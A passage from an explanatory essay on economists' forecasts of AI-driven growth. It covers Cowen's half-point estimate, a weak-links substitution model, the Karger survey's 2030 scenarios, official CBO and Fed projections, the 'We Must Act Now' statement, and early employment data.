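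Patel's counterexample was China, which grew by about 10% a year for decades, and Mowshowitz called it an "existence proof" for rapid growth. Cowen replied that China started from an income of about $200 a head. It could also copy what richer countries had already invented. China's experience is therefore good evidence that factories and power stations can multiply that fast, but poor evidence that new ideas can. Patel also asked what Cowen would have said to a farmer in 2000 BC who heard that growth would one day reach 2%. Cowen said he would have told the farmer that it would take a long time, and the farmer would have agreed, a view that would have been right for almost four thousand years before it became wrong.

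Cowen's last argument is about financial markets. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes up real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). He told Patel in 2024 that interest rates and stock prices looked "startlingly normal", and wrote in February 2025 that prices still did not reflect expectations of a rapid transformation, even though traders knew about AI.

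Mowshowitz titled this part of his review "The Efficient Market Hypothesis is False", rejecting the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. *On not feeling the AGI* similarly suggests that venture capitalists either don't believe in AGI or can't imagine what it would mean. When Cowen challenged people worried about AI to turn their fears into investment advice, the newsletter Slow Boring answered that their advice had mostly been optimistic, and that "buy Nvidia" had paid off well.

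Traders underestimated the demand for AI chips, but a chipmaker can prosper in an economy that grows at 2%. Cowen described Anthropic in July 2026 as a trillion-dollar company. Investors who pay that much expect large profits from AI, but they could also get them without faster growth overall. Interest rates are a better gauge of expected growth, though government borrowing and inflation risk also affect them.

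### The weak-links model

Cost disease, slow drug approval and the O-ring model have a common structure, which economists can write as a formula. Let x be the input to tasks that AI can do and z the input to all other tasks, with both equal to 1 at the start. Let s be the share of total cost that goes to the AI tasks, and σ the elasticity of substitution. Output is then

Y = [s × x^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s) × z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

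When σ is below 1, the power on x is negative. If AI makes its tasks free, x grows without limit and the first term shrinks to zero. With z fixed at 1, output ends up multiplied by

(1−s)^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 this is simply 1/(1−s). The table gives the result for different values.

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 0.7% more output | 2% more | 6% more |
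| 50% | 26% more | 2 times as much | 8 times |
| 95% | 2.7 times as much | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Free software would thus add almost nothing, while automating nearly everything would transform the economy. Most of the gain comes late in the process. At σ = 0.5, automating the first 50% adds an amount equal to the economy's original output, while going from 90% to 95% adds ten times that amount.

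Cowen's half point corresponds to a low position in this table. Over 30 years it makes output about 16% larger, which at σ = 0.5 requires about 14% of the economy to become free. If the half of the economy he considers dynamic became free in that time, output would double, adding about 2.3 points a year. If the workers and machines no longer needed there also all moved to the remaining tasks, output would quadruple, adding 4.7 points a year. Nobody expects half of all goods to become free, so these are upper limits, but they are far above half a point. The dispute is over how much AI can automate, and how soon.

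Jones and Christopher Tonetti use a fuller model in their paper on how weak links "tame the growth explosion", and they too find that AI raises growth slowly. Coey reports that the model shows a gain of only 4% by 2040 and that a growth explosion might not become detectable until after 2100. Jones wrote about the subject again in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he thinks AI will probably be "the most transformative technology of the modern era" and that its capabilities will keep growing very rapidly, but that it will add only modestly to growth in the medium term. His forecast is therefore close to Cowen's, even though he expects AI to become very capable.

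### Bottlenecks in 2026

A bottleneck should be easiest to see in software, because AI has sped up coding so much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

The weak-links formula can reproduce those numbers. At σ = 0.5, making coding 2.8 times as productive raises releases by 30% if coding accounts for about 36% of the work behind a release. Even unlimited coding productivity would then raise releases by at most 56%. This is only an illustration, because the 180% gain in coding is the top of the range and the true elasticity is unknown. But it shows how a huge improvement in one task can lead to a modest improvement in the product.

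The finding supports Cowen's view of AI that mainly speeds up coding. It doesn't show what will happen when AI also decides what to build, tests it and fixes what users complain about, because those tasks would no longer be bottlenecks. More capable systems would increase s as well as x. The lack of extra downloads may be harder to overcome, since users have limited time and attention for new programs.

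Adoption is also incomplete. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. This fits Cowen's picture of a fast sector and a slow remainder. But the figures count a firm that uses AI to draft a few emails the same as one that automates a whole department, and they cannot show how quickly firms would adopt an agent that needed little supervision. Cowen suggests in a podcast interview, Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, that adoption may be a bigger bottleneck than intelligence. If he is right, better models alone will not speed up adoption much, though they will if firms are holding back because today's models need too much checking.

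### Reasons without a derivation

Cowen has given many reasons for expecting slow growth, and several of them would still apply if AI became much more capable, so his forecast is not purely a matter of habit. Those reasons also count against Mowshowitz's suggestion that a half-point increase makes sense only if AI progress stalls, since Jones and Tonetti show how bottlenecks can keep growth low.

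The number itself is harder to defend, because none of Cowen's arguments yields half a point in particular, and most would fit one or two points just as well. His argument from steady growth comes closest to normalcy bias, because it relies on a pattern whose cause he admits he does not know. His estimate has also barely moved since 2023, while models have gone from answering questions to working for hours on their own. One would expect this under the O-ring model, as long as people remain the weakest link. Cowen has not said how much higher his estimate would be if AI could run a hospital or a university without people.

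## What economists and officials forecast when asked about very capable AI

Neither Acemoglu nor Cowen has given a growth figure for a world in which AI can do most human work. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and 14 co-authors asked other economists for one in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in March 2026. They described three levels of AI capability and asked for a growth forecast assuming each one, so respondents could not justify a low number by doubting that the technology would arrive.

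### Three scenarios for 2030

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organizations), 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and 401 members of the public. It took about eight hours to complete and paid experts $100 an hour, so their answers are probably more considered than those in an ordinary poll.

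Each scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people can. In the slow scenario, AI is a good assistant that can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and complete half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can complete almost all five-day programming jobs, run laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drive taxis anywhere a person could. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days and run businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can work in any home or factory.

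On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The AI experts' averages were within about two percentage points of these. AI agents already often complete a day's worth of programming, so that part of the slow scenario has largely come true four years early.

The table shows the median forecasts of annual GDP growth in the United States.

| | Economists, 2025–2029 | AI experts, 2025–2029 | Superforecasters, 2025–2029 | Economists, 2045–2049 | AI experts, 2045–2049 | Superforecasters, 2045–2049 |
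|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scenario assumed | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Slow | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Moderate | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

Economists expected the rapid scenario to change work more than growth. They expected labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. Karger's team attributed roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Since fewer people would be working, the economists expected output per hour to grow 4% a year, about twice the recent rate. They were quite unsure of these forecasts. The typical economist gave an 80% chance that GDP growth in the late 2040s would be between 1% and 7%.

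### Disagreement about AI, or about economics

Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". Karger's team tested this by splitting up the variance, or spread, in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. Some of it comes from each economist's own uncertainty, and some from disagreement between economists. Both can be about which scenario will happen or how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario.

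| Share of the variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Differences between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

The bottom row adds up to about 5%, and nearly all of that is individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario to expect. Disagreement between economists about capability accounts for only 0.3%, against 16.1% for disagreement about its effects, so on this measure Cunningham was wrong about these economists. The survey's organizers attributed the whole 5% to "disagreement about AI capabilities themselves" in a summary that Cowen quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, where he called the results the best estimates available for some time to come.

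To calculate this measure, however, Karger's team had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, because they had asked for a full range of outcomes only for the rapid scenario and for the forecast without a scenario. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the calculation therefore counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a dispute about economics.

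The other weakness is that views about capability cannot affect growth forecasts much when people expect similar growth in every scenario. Suppose the economists had expected 15% growth in the rapid scenario, as Korinek and colleagues do in their extreme one, and had still given that scenario a 14% chance. If nothing else changed, differences between scenarios would make up about 90% of the variance instead of 5%. So the 5% share mostly reflects the modest growth that economists expect from rapid progress, which is what the critics dispute.

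### Is 3.5% the bias itself?

Mowshowitz suspected that many people reject forecasts of very high growth because they doubt AI will become that capable. These economists accepted the capability for the sake of argument and still forecast only one percentage point more growth than they otherwise expected. US growth last averaged more than 3.5% a year over a decade from 1992 to 2001, when no machine could run a company. A critic can fairly call it normalcy bias to expect about the same growth from AI that outperforms people at most tasks.

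The economists' most common reason for their forecasts was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. The next most common were aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that unrest or a mass exit from the workforce would reduce growth.

These reasons are stronger for 2030 than for 2050. The earlier forecast covers average growth from 2025 to 2029, before the rapid scenario has fully arrived, so even someone who expects explosive growth later might answer 3.3%. By the late 2040s, firms would have had almost 20 years to build power plants and reorganize, with AI doing much of the work. Aging would also matter less if machines could replace the missing workers.

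Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who participated, found the results shocking. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), the blogger reports having given the rapid scenario a 49% chance and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, in answers to equivalent questions from a related survey. Bayesian Investor thought many of the published forecasts would prove too low by a factor of about ten. To the blogger, other forecasters seemed to have relied too heavily on past growth rates, and perhaps to have imagined that AI progress would stop in 2030.

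The scenarios describe AI in 2030 but not in 2050, so an economist who answered 3.5% for the late 2040s may have pictured AI that had hardly improved in 20 years, or AI that had improved but met bottlenecks. The survey therefore doesn't fully separate beliefs about capability from beliefs about growth at the longer horizon. Bayesian Investor also doubted that anyone can separate them so far ahead, since sufficiently capable AI could found its own companies instead of waiting for existing ones to adopt it.

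The median AI company employee also forecast 2.5% growth to 2030, as did superforecasters, who have no professional attachment to growth theory. If this forecast reflects a bias, the bias isn't limited to economists.

But the AI employees may not be typical. Karger's team listed about 2,200 people in the industry, and only 30 completed the survey. Bayesian Investor suspected that those who saw the least impact from AI were the most willing to take time off work to complete it. All the groups may also share a bias, because the survey displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger's team acknowledge that this may have pulled everyone's forecasts toward those rates.

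AI experts and economists also differ more than their medians for 2030 suggest. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of AI experts expected growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s, while a quarter of economists expected 4.5% or more. AI experts disagree about whether growth will be explosive, and few economists expect it to be.

Respondents to a related panel survey in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario higher odds but made nearly the same economic forecasts. This is consistent with the economists' median answers, which imply that moving ten percentage points of probability from the moderate to the rapid scenario adds only 0.07 percentage points to expected growth by 2030. But such a small effect also means that news of faster AI progress would hardly change their growth forecasts.

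### What official projections assume

Most official projections are even lower. Karger's team compared the economists' 2.5% with nine other forecasts for 2025–2029, and eight of them were between 1.9% and 2.1%. These included projections by Federal Reserve policymakers and by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for Congress. For the late 2040s, the CBO and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, project between 1.3% and 1.6%.

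The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects total factor productivity to grow by 0.8% a year in 2025–2029 and 1.1% a year in the late 2040s, compared with about 1% recently. The CBO therefore does not expect a large rise in productivity growth, whatever gain from AI its forecast includes.

The CBO's budget baseline is partly a convention because it assumes that current tax and spending laws will stay in place, even when the CBO expects Congress to change them. That rule doesn't apply to technology. The CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so its productivity forecast is a real judgment. Still, a middle estimate may give little weight to a scenario with a 14% chance, so an official could publish a forecast of 2% growth while worrying about a very different outcome. The Federal Reserve's "longer run" growth figure is closer to a pure convention because it is the rate policymakers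 expect if no further shocks occur, and transformative AI would be an enormous shock.

The CBO projects a labor force participation rate of about 62% in 2050. The surveyed economists expect 58.3% when not asked to assume a particular AI scenario, a difference of roughly 10 million people. They forecast 59.2% even in the slow scenario, so most of the gap has little to do with how fast AI advances and is not good evidence that the CBO ignored AI.

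Some officials are more optimistic. The White House budget office forecasts 2.8% growth, the only one of the nine figures above the economists' median, but its projections assume that the president's policies take effect, so AI may not be the reason. In November 2025, before he became chairman of the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh argued in the Wall Street Journal that AI would raise productivity and hold down inflation. Researchers at the OECD have estimated that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth in the most exposed countries over a decade. The top of that range would be hard to reconcile with a 2% growth projection.

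Officials can also decline to forecast when they are uncertain. In July 2026 China chose not to set a numerical target for new urban jobs over the next five years, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which reposted a report from the newsletter Platformer.

### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a three-point statement. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the organizers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation group METR, and Anton Korinek, who was on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic.

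The signatories warn that AI "may become radically more powerful" within ten years. They say this "could drive an unprecedented transformation of our economy, larger than the Industrial Revolution" and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and benefits such as much higher living standards. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects now and build institutions to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

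Nearly 2,000 people signed within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, and the total later passed 2,500, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. The signatories included Cowen, Acemoglu and Paul Krugman, as well as former officials such as Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, and Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, according to *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

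In remarks that Smith quoted on Noahpinion, Acemoglu said that he could not have signed the first draft and "had a hand in revising it". He agreed most strongly with the ending of the version he signed, because he regards the pursuit of AGI as a plan to displace people from meaningful work. Smith guessed that Acemoglu contributed the phrase about steering AI, which seems likely, though Acemoglu did not confirm it. By signing, he therefore endorsed a policy at least as much as a forecast.

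The words "may" and "could" let people with very different forecasts sign the same text. An economist might see a 90% chance of 2.5% growth and a 10% chance of 15%. Her average forecast would be 3.75%, but her median would be 2.5%, the same as that of a colleague who rules out any transformation. Only she could sign without contradicting herself. Cowen's half point and Acemoglu's small productivity gain are what each considers most likely, so neither had to abandon his forecast to sign.

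The signatures are good evidence that these economists can imagine transformative AI, and so don't have the crudest form of normalcy bias. They don't show much about how likely the signatories think it is, because "could" fits both a 2% chance and a 60% chance, which call for very different preparations.

People also refused to sign the statement for reasons unrelated to their forecasts. Smith objected that it named no policies, so signing might associate him with whatever the organizers proposed later. He said he would reconsider if they became specific. He also thought that nobody can steer AI toward helping workers, because inventors don't know how businesses will use their inventions. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists, but hospitals then hired more of them at higher salaries.

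Andrew McAfee, a longtime co-author of Brynjolfsson's, thought the statement was too cautious in its claims about AI and called for intervention too readily. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he wrote that an economic transformation was between likely and certain, though he doubted that an unprecedented one would come by 2030. He proposed that the statement call for the ability to respond quickly instead of for steering. McAfee may well expect more from AI than some signatories do, so whether someone signed is a poor guide to whether they have normalcy bias.

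### What has happened to jobs

Smith based his case for doing nothing partly on employment rates. In July, he noted on Noahpinion that the rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 were about the same as before ChatGPT. The rate for young college graduates had barely changed, and one recent study found that companies adopting AI hired more workers than other companies in their industry.

Employment rates could stay flat even if the kinds of work people do change. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a restaurant still counts as employed. A loss of 1.5 million white-collar jobs would be only about 1% of American employment, and it would not lower the employment rate if those people found other work.

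In 2025, "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, used payroll data to show a 13% relative fall in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. By August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab put the gap at 19% but still found no widespread displacement. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were the main cause, the link would probably be stronger.

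Which jobs count as "exposed" also depends on the measure used. Lichtenberg reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure and found that they differed most on the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

In a June 2026 Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific. Even if AI had already eliminated 1.5 million jobs, that would do little to show which of the surveyed economists' forecasts is right, because they expect AI to eliminate about seven times as many by 2050 in the rapid scenario.
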